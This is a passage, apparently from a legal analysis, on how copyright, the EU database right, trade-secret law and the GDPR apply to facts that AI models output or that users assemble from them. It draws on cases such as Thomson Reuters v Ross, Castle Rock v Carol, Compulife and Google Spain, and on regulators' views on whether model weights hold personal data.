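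Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to teach its search engine which passages answered which questions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, and the contractors turned thousands of headnotes into questions. Thomson Reuters sued, and ROSS Intelligence (2025) replied in a court filing that it had used 0.076% of more than 28 million headnotes and that its answers contained no Westlaw content.

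The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left originality to a jury and then changed his mind. According to ABA Journal (2025), he found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes at issue and sent the rest to trial. He compared the editor who writes a headnote to a sculptor, who makes something new by choosing what to cut away. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that, in his view, even a headnote that copies a passage word for word could be original, because the editor chose which part of the opinion to include.

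On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with him. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the case was an ordinary copyright dispute despite the technology. The court held that the headnotes had a creative spark and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross was defunct by then, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

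Critics of the ruling rely on the merger doctrine. If people can express an idea in only a few ways, copyright does not cover the wording, because whoever owned the wording would in effect own the idea. Before the ruling, the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) supported Ross, arguing that merger rules out copyright in individual headnotes. After the ruling, Dave Hansen argued in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong and harmed fair use. Judge Bibas had rejected the merger defence because a writer can word a point of law in many ways.

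One headnote in the case illustrates the objection. It covers the sentence in Feist that defines originality, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware printed the two side by side in its opinion. The headnote keeps the Supreme Court's definition almost intact but drops a few words, including a remark about copying from other works. It is hard to state that definition accurately in one sentence without sounding like the Court or the headnote. The objection is weaker where an editor has condensed several pages into a few lines, since two editors would probably write different lines.

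Suppose a newsletter condenses a long planning file into the sentence "Halden Instruments leased clean-room space in Leeds". The newsletter could cite Ross and argue that it chose this fact out of hundreds. It would probably lose, because the fact can hardly be worded any other way. Ross's contractors had also kept close to Westlaw's text. For the 2,243 headnotes, the memo questions were so similar to the headnotes, and so unlike the opinions, that Judge Bibas thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. A model that states the fact about the lease in its own words does not copy text in this way.

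The ruling poses a greater risk to developers than to users. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, notes that Judge Bibas counted one fair-use factor in Ross's favour because the public never received the headnotes. Ross lost mainly because its product threatened Westlaw's business and a possible market for headnotes as training data. A developer that trains a rival reference product on someone's summaries could therefore lose even if no answer ever repeats one. However, Ross's system did not generate text, and a court might be more lenient with a general-purpose model, which does not compete with a particular database.

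### Facts that an author made up

Copyright did not protect Rural's four false listings, even though Rural had invented them. American courts generally treat a statement as a fact if its author presented it as true. In Corbello v. Valli (2020), a case about the musical *Jersey Boys*, a federal appeals court held that an author who offers a book as a true account cannot later claim that parts of it are fiction to gain copyright protection for them. So planting a false entry in a directory to catch copiers does not make the directory a protected work, though the entry may help to prove where a model's answer came from.

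The result is different for novelists and screenwriters, who present their inventions as fiction. In 1994, the publisher Carol released *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 quiz questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. One asked about a Pez dispenser that Jerry puts on Elaine's leg during a piano recital. The producer, Castle Rock, sued, and Carol argued that the book only reported facts about the programme. The appeals court disagreed in Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing (1998), because a writer had invented the Pez dispenser incident, unlike the names of the actors or the location of the set.

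The court also treated *Seinfeld* as a single work and considered the questions together. The book drew on 84 of the 86 episodes broadcast by then, with an average of fewer than eight questions per episode. Each question took a trivial amount, but the court held that the 643 fragments together were enough to infringe. It rejected Carol's fair use defense, even though Castle Rock had shown little interest in publishing quizzes itself, and Carol had to pay $403,000.

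This reasoning applies readily to a database of triples. The GPT-4.1 database includes tens of thousands of fictional characters, and a question such as "What did Jerry put on Elaine's leg?" differs from a triple only in form. Suppose a novelist writes a thriller about an invented firm whose engineers move secretly to Leeds. Anyone may use the triple (engineer, moved to, Leeds) if it is about Halden's staff, but the same triple is part of a protected story if it is about the novelist's characters.

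Warner Bros. v. RDR Books (2008) shows a limit on an author's control. Steven Vander Ark, a fan, wrote *The Harry Potter Lexicon*, an encyclopedia with 2,437 entries on the characters, spells and places in J. K. Rowling's novels. A New York judge followed the *Seinfeld* case and held that the entries copied Rowling's expression. But the judge did not consider the encyclopedia an adaptation, because it rearranged the story alphabetically. The judge also held that Rowling had no monopoly on reference guides to her books.

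The *Lexicon* lost on fair use because it took too much, often in Rowling's own words, and because it copied heavily from two short companion books she had written as reference works. Readers who had the *Lexicon* might not buy the companion books. The court banned publication and awarded $6,750, and the publisher later released a revised version.

No court has set a number of facts at which a guide becomes unlawful. A list of a dozen characters and their family ties is close to what any review contains, while a database of every event involving each character is much closer to the *Lexicon*. Purpose also matters, because a scholar's index helps people study the novel, while a full set of scenes in order could replace it, even if both came from the same triples.

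In October 2025, a New York court applied similar reasoning to a model's answers. Judge Stein, who is also hearing the Times case, was deciding whether a group of authors could proceed with a claim about ChatGPT's outputs. He compared George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* with a ChatGPT summary of a few hundred words that repeated its plot, characters and themes. In his view, a jury could find the two substantially similar even after setting aside the elements that copyright does not cover. The authors' examples also included ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel to another Martin novel.

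The judge ruled only that the claim was plausible and left fair use for later. In *Copyright Winter Is Coming (to Wikipedia?)* (2025), the copyright scholar Matthew Sag objected that the decision set the bar for similarity far too low and would threaten Wikipedia's plot summaries. The objection is reasonable, because most readers would not accept a one-page plot summary as a replacement for a novel of nearly 300,000 words, and the *Lexicon* ruling leaves room for such summaries to qualify as fair use. But if fair use is the only protection, the person who writes the summary has to prove that it applies.

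Judge Stein had been stricter with a claim about news summaries. In April 2025, he dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim that ChatGPT unlawfully abridged its articles, because the bullet-point summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. It is easier to summarize a news story without taking the reporter's expression than to do the same with a novel, because the plot is part of what the novelist created.

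### Retelling a news article

The same distinction is before the EU's Court of Justice in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that when a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, its answer described a pool measuring 25 by 15 by 5 metres and holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics of the plan. The article contained none of this, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

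Like Company relies on Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive rather than claiming copyright in its articles. Article 15 gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications by internet services. The right lasts for two years after publication and does not cover single words or very short extracts. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the Hungarian court's questions factually unclear and urged the judges to keep this right separate from authors' copyright.

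On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, sets out his reasoning. The publishers' right protects the investment in a publication and gives nobody a monopoly on the news. Facts therefore stay free. A chatbot's use of an article can infringe in two situations:

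- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Rijo adds that Szpunar does not think paraphrasing by itself makes an answer lawful. A chatbot could change every sentence and still follow the article's way of telling the story. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against them. He thought Like Company's dolphin example probably did not infringe. An answer full of invented details can hardly replace the article, though it may mislead the reader about what the site reported.

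Suppose a newspaper reports Halden's move to Leeds and Gemini retrieves the article. On Szpunar's test, Gemini may list the eight engineers, the date and the lease, but it may not retell the report, with its opening scene and order of revelations, so closely that nobody needs to read the original. If Gemini's software broke through a paywall to fetch the report, Google could be liable even if the answer contained only bare facts. Those facts would still be free for a user to put in a spreadsheet, because Szpunar objects to the way the chatbot got the article.

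Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, addresses the trained model only indirectly. He advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an online use of a press publication. He still concludes that training involves reproducing protected works, and he examines the trained model separately under that heading. The exception for text and data mining generally permits these reproductions, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

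Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. His opinion does not bind the Court, but the judges usually follow such advice. If they do so here, they will decide the case without settling whether a model contains copies of its training data, on which the Munich and London courts differed. According to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), the judgment should come within about six months of the opinion.

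Szpunar believes that his test leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this, citing the opinion's own point that Google uses the same bots to index pages for its search engine and to fetch them for its chatbot. A publisher that blocks the bots may therefore disappear from search results, while Google can turn to another publisher. Google told AFP that publishers have many controls and can object to the use of their content. But a right to refuse is of little use to a small site like Like Company's, which depends on advertising, if refusing means losing its readers.

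### Protecting the investment in a database

The EU also gives database makers a right that American law lacks. Under Article 7 of the 1996 database directive, someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years and does not require originality, so an alphabetical directory can qualify. It comes close to the "sweat of the brow" protection that the Supreme Court rejected in Feist. The United Kingdom has kept a similar right since leaving the EU.

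Article 7(5) forbids repeatedly and systematically extracting or reusing insubstantial parts of a database if this conflicts with the database's normal exploitation or unreasonably harms its maker's legitimate interests. In British Horseracing Board v William Hill (2004), the Court of Justice explained that the rule is meant to stop people from rebuilding all or a substantial part of a database through repeated small extractions.

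Suppose a company has verified the profiles of 50,000 engineers and put them online. A user who looks up 40 of them takes 0.08% of the database. If a competitor's software looks up a different 40 every day, it will have 14,600 profiles after a year, or 29%. No single day's extraction is substantial, but the year's total probably is. Article 7(5) of the EU Database Directive lets the company object before the competitor finishes.

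Halden could not use this right for its own staff list. The Horseracing Board had spent heavily on its database of races and runners, but the Court held that only the cost of finding and checking existing information counts, not the cost of creating data, such as deciding which horses would run. Halden knows who works there because it hired them, and typing up the list takes little further investment. The company with the 50,000 profiles is in a better position because it collected and verified facts that already existed.

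The three questions about Halden also don't take a substantial part of anyone's database. Each answer came from a different source, and the eight engineers would be a tiny fraction of a professional network. Article 7(5) matters for someone who runs a recursive extraction over a whole industry and ends up with most of what a specialist directory contains.

Such a person might reply that the facts came from a model and not from the directory. But the Court has held that the right can cover extraction from a source other than the database itself, in a case where William Hill had taken its racing data from newspapers and a data feed. In Directmedia v Freiburg (2008), a publisher preparing an anthology of 1,000 poems consulted a university's list of the 1,100 most important German poems written between 1730 and 1900. The anthology included 856 poems from the list. The publisher had judged each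 poem for itself and taken the texts from its own sources. The Court held that this could still count as extraction, because contents can pass from one database to another without any technical copying.

These cases suggest that a model's weights could be another indirect source, but this would be hard to prove because a model may have learned an engineer's employer from the directory, a conference programme or both. The directory's maker would need distinctive evidence, such as its own errors or planted entries appearing in the model's answers. A list drawn from a model may also lack the verification that the directory's maker paid for, since about a quarter of the GPT-4.1 database was false or uncheckable.

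CV-Online Latvia v Melons (2021) added a test of economic harm. CV-Online ran a database of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that indexed job sites and linked to them, showing each advertisement's job title, employer, place and date. The Court held that copying and indexing a substantial part of a freely accessible database is extraction and reuse, but that the database's maker can prohibit it only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. The Court wanted national judges to weigh that risk against the interests of users and of competitors who build new services from the information.

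On this test, a chatbot is fairly safe if it links to the directory and sends it visitors, but not if it answers every question from the directory's contents, so that subscribers cancel. Copying the database for training is a separate act. The 2019 directive's exception for text and data mining covers extraction under Article 7(1) if the developer had lawful access and the owner has not opted out. The exception does not list Article 7(5), so it is arguable whether it covers a service that keeps taking small parts from a database after training.

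### A secret made of public parts

Trade-secret law can protect a collection of facts if the collection is secret and someone obtained it improperly. The EU's 2016 directive protects information that is not generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so the individual facts may be public. American federal law also lists compilations among the things that can be trade secrets. Governments use a similar idea when they classify a collection of documents that are each unclassified.

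Compulife v. Newman is the American case most similar to extracting facts from a model. Compulife had built a database of life insurance premiums and let anyone request free quotes on a public website. Competitors hired a hacker, whose software requested quotes for every combination of personal details in one New York postcode and one in Florida, collecting more than 43 million quotes in four days. A judge first ruled that the competitors could not have stolen a secret from a public website.

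In 2020, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set that ruling aside. It said that a single quote was not secret, but the whole collection could be, because no person could have gathered it by hand. Compulife had let the public look up as many quotes as people could manage, but that permission did not automatically extend to a robot. The court sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the competitors had taken a large enough block of data to amount to taking the database, and whether they had used improper means. The judge found for Compulife the second time, and the appeals court upheld the finding in 2024.

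The court compared the robot to the aeroplane in DuPont v. Christopher (1970). Photographers in that case flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas and took pictures before there was a roof over the equipment. Anyone in the air could see the layout, but another federal appeals court held that taking the pictures was improper. DuPont had taken reasonable precautions, and that court did not expect it to cover an unfinished plant.

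Halden's lawyers might compare a language model to the aeroplane, since it joined facts that no competitor would have put together by hand, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, Compulife's competitors took Compulife's own collection from its server, whereas the facts about Halden came from a landlord, a conference organiser and the engineers themselves, and could be read without getting round any limit. Second, a person could easily manage three questions. American law treats independent derivation as a lawful way to learn a trade secret, and the EU directive also permits independent discovery.

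The plan to build a glucose sensor in Leeds can still be a trade secret while it stays in Halden's files. An employee who sells those files, or a competitor who buys them knowing where they came from, would break the law, but a competitor who works out the plan from public pieces does not. If enough people in the industry work it out, the plan stops being secret. Halden's best chance of protecting it was therefore to act before those pieces became public, by asking the landlord to keep the lease confidential and the engineers to leave their old projects off their profiles.

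## When does data protection law cover facts about people in a model?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers information about an identifiable living person even if the information is true and public. It therefore applies to a model's answer about one of Halden's engineers, and to most tables that a user builds from several such answers. Regulators disagree about whether it also applies to the model's weights. The GDPR's closest American counterpart, a California law, excludes most public information.

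### What counts as personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The information need not include a name. If only one engineer left Halden's old office in April, "the engineer who left in April" identifies her to anyone with a staff list. Courts and authorities decide whether a person is identifiable by considering all the means that the holder of the information, or someone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

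The EU's Court of Justice interprets "relating to" broadly. In Nowak (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted a copy of his marked exam script, the Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments therefore related to both the candidate and the examiner. Similarly, the triple (engineer A, married to, engineer B) is personal data about two people.

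A fact about a group can also be personal data about each member. Anyone who has the names of eight engineers learns something about each of them from the statement "All eight engineers worked on glucose sensors." An average usually does not relate to any particular person unless the group is very small. If two colleagues earn £60,000 on average and one of them earns £55,000, she can work out that the other earns £65,000. The GDPR does not protect companies, dead people or fictional characters, so Halden's lease is not personal data. A false statement about a living person is still personal data, and the person has a right to have it corrected.

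In the Halden example, the answers and the user's table clearly hold personal data, because the answers name the engineers and the table organises what the answers contain. Whether the weights also hold personal data is disputed, and this matters because it determines what an engineer can demand. If the weights hold her data, she can ask the developer to erase it from the model itself, and blocking certain answers may not be enough.

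### Do the weights hold personal data?

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection in Germany concluded that large language models do not store personal data. Software splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how often such fragments follow one another in different contexts. The Commissioner sees this as knowledge of German, not of Mia Müller. It contrasts the fragments with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice had treated as personal data where they could identify a particular person.

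Researchers had already extracted personal details from models, but the Hamburg authority doubted that this proved the models stored those details. A model can produce a true detail by coincidence, and checking this requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. The attacks also take expertise and may be illegal, and the Court of Justice disregards means of identification that the law forbids or that take disproportionate effort. In the authority's view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The authority also considers it lawful for a company to use a model whose developer broke data protection law when training it.

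The argument from tokens would also exclude ordinary files from the definition of personal data. The bytes of a document on a hard disk mean nothing one by one, yet the document is personal data if software can turn them back into a sentence about Mia Müller. The authority answers a similar comparison with encryption by pointing out, correctly, that no key restores a model's entire training data. But one recoverable fact about one person is enough to meet the definition.

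Later research has also weakened the argument about effort. Hu and colleagues drew facts about people out of GPT-4.1 at low cost by asking ordinary questions, and a user can check many such facts on the web without the training data. Yona and colleagues also found a neuron for Obama, which is hard to explain if weights hold only patterns of language. The Hamburg view is more plausible for people like Halden's engineers, because GPT-4o rarely named an ordinary person's occupation correctly.

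In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected any blanket answer. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) replies that it does not, and that authorities must assess each model. The assessment has roughly four steps:

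1. The authority checks whether the developer designed the model to give out personal data from its training, as with a model that imitates one person's voice. Such a model is not anonymous.
2. For any other model, the authority considers the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out. It takes into account the training data, who can use the model, what else those people may know, the cost and time involved, and the available technology.
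3. It estimates how likely it is that someone could extract personal data directly from the weights, and how likely it is that queries would produce such data, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used.
4. It examines the developer's evidence, such as how the developer chose and filtered sources, whether the training method limits the influence of any single record, and how the model withstood known attacks. A developer that cannot document effective measures may be in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

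The third step is very hard to pass. If a developer's safeguards worked for 99.9% of a million people, the other 1,000 would still be exposed and the model would not be anonymous. GPT-4.1 would almost certainly fail. A small model that only a company's own staff can use might pass, because the EDPB accepts that the risk is lower when fewer people can use a model and they have fewer methods. But a model that passes today may fail later if someone finds a better way to question it.

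The test is also hard to apply to correct guesses, such as a native language inferred from a name, because they show little about what the weights hold. An authority would need to separate recall from guessing, and one way is to compare real names with scrambled ones, as Staufer does.

Not all German regulators have followed Hamburg. In July 2025, the federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), announced a consultation on AI models and said that they can reproduce personal information from their training data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) go further in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, arguing that the GDPR still applies to a system after training because all large language models memorise some of their data.

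The difference between these views matters to companies that use other people's models. Under Hamburg's approach, a firm that buys a model does not have to consider how the developer obtained its data. Under the EDPB's approach, the firm must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully if the model still holds personal data. The firm should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that such a check would take considerable effort. If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the EDPB agrees with Hamburg that an earlier violation does not make later use of the model unlawful.

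### Data that is personal for some holders and not for others

In EDPS v SRB (2025), the Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the authors' names with codes, kept the key, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the authors. The Board could identify them, so it had to tell them in advance that Deloitte might receive their comments.

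The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already given a similar account, in which a model contains only the few personal details that appeared often in its training data, and a prompt is needed to retrieve them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices might therefore argue that, for its purposes, the weights hold no personal data. That argument is weak if its staff can easily type a name into the same model. It is stronger for a hosting company that stores an encrypted copy of the weights and cannot run it.

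In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The rule would have clarified that information is not personal data for an organisation merely because someone else can identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states opposed the change from February 2026. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, also opposed it, and the Supervisor warned that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

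The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition and added standards for replacing names with codes. They also agreed that developers could use sensitive data to train AI, subject to safeguards. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies (*AI*, 2026).

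The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* in early December 2026 that the Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The 2018 definition therefore still applies, as interpreted in EDPS v SRB.

### Google Spain and the overview of a person

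The Court of Justice considered the harm that collected facts can cause long before chatbots. In 1998, a Spanish newspaper printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The Spanish data protection authority took no action against the newspaper because it had published the notices lawfully, but it ordered Google to remove the links.

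In Google Spain (2014), the Court held that Google was itself responsible for processing the personal data in its search results. A search on a name gives the user "a structured overview of the information relating to that individual". Without the search engine, people could not have connected the information, or could have done so only with great difficulty. A person can therefore have a link removed from the results for their name even if the page is lawful and stays online. Google can keep the link if the public has a strong interest in the information, for example because of the person's role in public life.

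This reasoning fits a chatbot with retrieval even better than it fits a search engine. Instead of leaving the reader to open each link and put the profile together, a chatbot writes the profile itself, and may include something no reader would have noticed, such as the cat's name in a web page's code. Whether the overview comes as links or paragraphs makes no obvious difference to the person concerned.

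The Google Spain remedy is harder to apply to a model. Google can remove a link from the results for one name without changing other results. An answer from the weights has no link to remove, so the provider must stop the model from stating the fact in any wording. The remedy also covers only searches on a person's name, so it would not cover a question like "Which engineers moved from Halden to Leeds?", where the name appears only in the answer. An engineer named in the answer could still use the GDPR's broader rights to erasure and to object, which do not depend on how a question is worded.

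Models recall most about famous people, who have the weakest claims to removal because of the exception for public figures. Ordinary people have stronger claims, but the weights may contain little about them to remove. Retrieval finds what is online about ordinary people too, so the Google Spain reasoning helps them most when an answer is built from retrieved pages.

### Facts about one person that reveal another

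Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In a Lithuanian case, OT (2022), an official had to file a declaration of interests that named his spouse or partner, and an ethics commission would publish it online. The Court of Justice held that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing data covered by Article 9 even if the declaration never mentions orientation.

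A list of families can therefore contain sensitive data that nobody wrote down. If the user who built the Halden table asks the model for each engineer's partner, some of the eight names in the new column may reveal the sexual orientation of both the engineer and the partner. The EDPB cites an earlier Court ruling on organisations that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time. Under that ruling, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item to which no exception applies.

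One exception covers data that the person has clearly made public. According to the EDPB, it depends on whether the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. An engineer who writes about her wife on an open profile has probably done that for her own data, but she has not done it for her wife, who may never have wanted her name online. The exception therefore has to be checked separately for each person in the table.

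Access requests also become harder when facts concern several people. Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person obtain a copy of their data, but the copy must not harm the rights of others. If an engineer asks a provider for everything it holds about her, the provider may have to leave out details about colleagues mentioned with her. It may also fail to find all of her data. Models often recall a marriage in only one direction, so prompting the model with her name could produce no mention of her husband, even though asking about him would produce her name.

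Erasing one person's data can also fail because others can infer it from what remains about the group. Suppose one of the eight engineers has her move to Leeds erased from a chatbot's answers. The chatbot still lists the other seven, and a newsletter mentions that all eight of Halden's sensor engineers moved. Anyone with an older list of the sensor team can work out that she is the eighth. Removing the other seven names would solve this, but those engineers may not want that, and she has no right to demand it for them.

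Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and obliges whoever is responsible for the data to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. According to a 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, warning users that chatbots make mistakes does not satisfy this duty. Each wrong entry in a directory built from a model's answers could lead to a separate correction request, but the people concerned would usually have to discover the errors first.

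### The complaints by noyb and the Italian fine

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and offered only to block answers about the person, which would also have blocked accurate information. It also did not disclose what data it processed about the complainant or where the data came from. Because OpenAI's Irish company had become responsible for its European users, the Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which began handling it in September 2024.

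The second complaint, in March 2025, came from a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It told him that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Those true details made it clear that the answer was about him and his children. Later versions of ChatGPT searched the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model, which again depends on what the weights hold.

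The Italian authority, the Garante, went further than any other. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante soon ordered an emergency ban and began an investigation. It reached its decision in November 2024 and announced it the following month, fining OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the breach and ordered the company to run a public awareness campaign.

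On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the breach happened, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante issued its decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) argues that the ruling shows a structural weakness in enforcement. The ruling also creates an obvious incentive for a company under investigation to open an office elsewhere, because doing so could move the case.

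The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. By that account, neither of noyb's complaints had led to one by March 2026. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, refused in urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, accepting that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. None of these cases decided whether a chatbot's profile of a person or group is lawful.

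### Who is responsible when a user does the assembling?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that trains a model is the controller for the training, and a company that runs a public chatbot is generally the controller for its answers. VISCHER argues that those who trained a model are not automatically responsible for violations by its users, nor users for violations in training. Each of the three Halden answers could therefore be lawful even if the table made from them is not, and the user would then be responsible for the table.

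The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". A woman who asks a chatbot about her ancestors and living cousins, and keeps the family tree on her laptop, has no duties under it. She could lose the exemption by publishing the tree. In Lindqvist (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish had published web pages about 18 colleagues, much like a small staff directory that a chatbot can now help write. The pages included names, some telephone numbers and a remark about one colleague's injured foot. The Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not cover pages that an indefinite number of people could read.

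Because of the exemption for purely personal purposes, the GDPR might not apply to someone who uses a chatbot to compile a private file on a former partner. The former partner would then have to rely on criminal law against stalking or harassment. The provider cannot use the exemption, because an introductory passage of the GDPR states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The EDPB's taskforce also warned providers not to shift responsibility to users through their terms of service, for example with a clause making users responsible for what they type. The taskforce reasoned that a provider should expect people to enter personal data.

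A business has no such exemption. Suppose a competitor of Halden asks the three questions and keeps the table. It needs a legal basis, and without the engineers' consent it would probably rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB describes a test with three conditions:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real.
- The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim.
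- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

The competitor has a lawful interest in knowing what its rival is building, but it would probably fail on necessity, because it can infer the glucose sensor project from eight sensor engineers moving to Leeds without knowing their names. A recruiter who wants to offer the engineers jobs needs their names and so has a better case. The recruiter could also point out that people put their careers on professional networks partly so that recruiters will find them. A file on the engineers' partners or health would be much harder to justify.

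A business that obtains data about someone from another source must normally tell that person within a month. For a competitor, that would mean writing to the eight engineers and revealing its interest in Halden. A business is exempt if informing people would take disproportionate effort, but that is hard to claim for eight people whose employer and city are in the table. The EDPB accepts this exception for data scraped from the web only where its conditions are fully met.

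### California and the argument that models are not databases

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to know about, correct and delete personal information that businesses hold. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 clarified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Because this wording depends on what a system can output, it avoids the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB about how weights store information.

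The definition of personal information covers anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household, so it covers some groups directly. However, it excludes publicly available information, which includes government records, facts that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public, and facts disclosed by someone the person told without restricting the audience. Nearly everything in the Halden answers would count as publicly available, since it came from professional profiles, a conference programme and a property notice.

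The Act may protect a conclusion drawn from public facts even when it does not protect the facts themselves. It counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In an advisory opinion in 2022, California's attorney general concluded that people have a right to know such inferences, even if the business found the underlying information in public sources. On that reading, a business need not disclose that an engineer moved and once worked on sensors, but it must disclose that it has marked her as likely to leave her job.

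These rights have several limits. The Act covers only businesses above a certain size or with large amounts of data, so it doesn't apply to a curious individual or a small recruiter. The right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the person, not information a developer scraped from other people's websites. The rights to know, correct and delete don't cover household data, although the Act's definition of personal information includes it. American court rulings on aggregated location records restrict the police, not companies.

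*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a policy brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, disputes the idea that models store personal data. It defines memorisation as reproducing training text exactly or almost exactly, and argues that this is rare. In one study, researchers confirmed 604 such extracts in more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. In another, between 0.03% and 1.4% of the outputs of several open models contained recoverable training text. Repeated text and predictable strings, such as phone numbers in standard contact lines, account for a disproportionate share of memorised text. The brief concludes that privacy risk arises mainly when a model gives an answer and someone uses it, and that regulating models as databases would discourage valuable technology.

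The brief's account of federal law is largely sound. American privacy statutes regulate particular organisations and uses. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but does not cover a general-purpose developer merely because the developer's training text mentions someone's illness. The brief accepts that using a model can create legal duties. A business that relies on a chatbot's profile to decide whom to hire could have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs reports used for such decisions.

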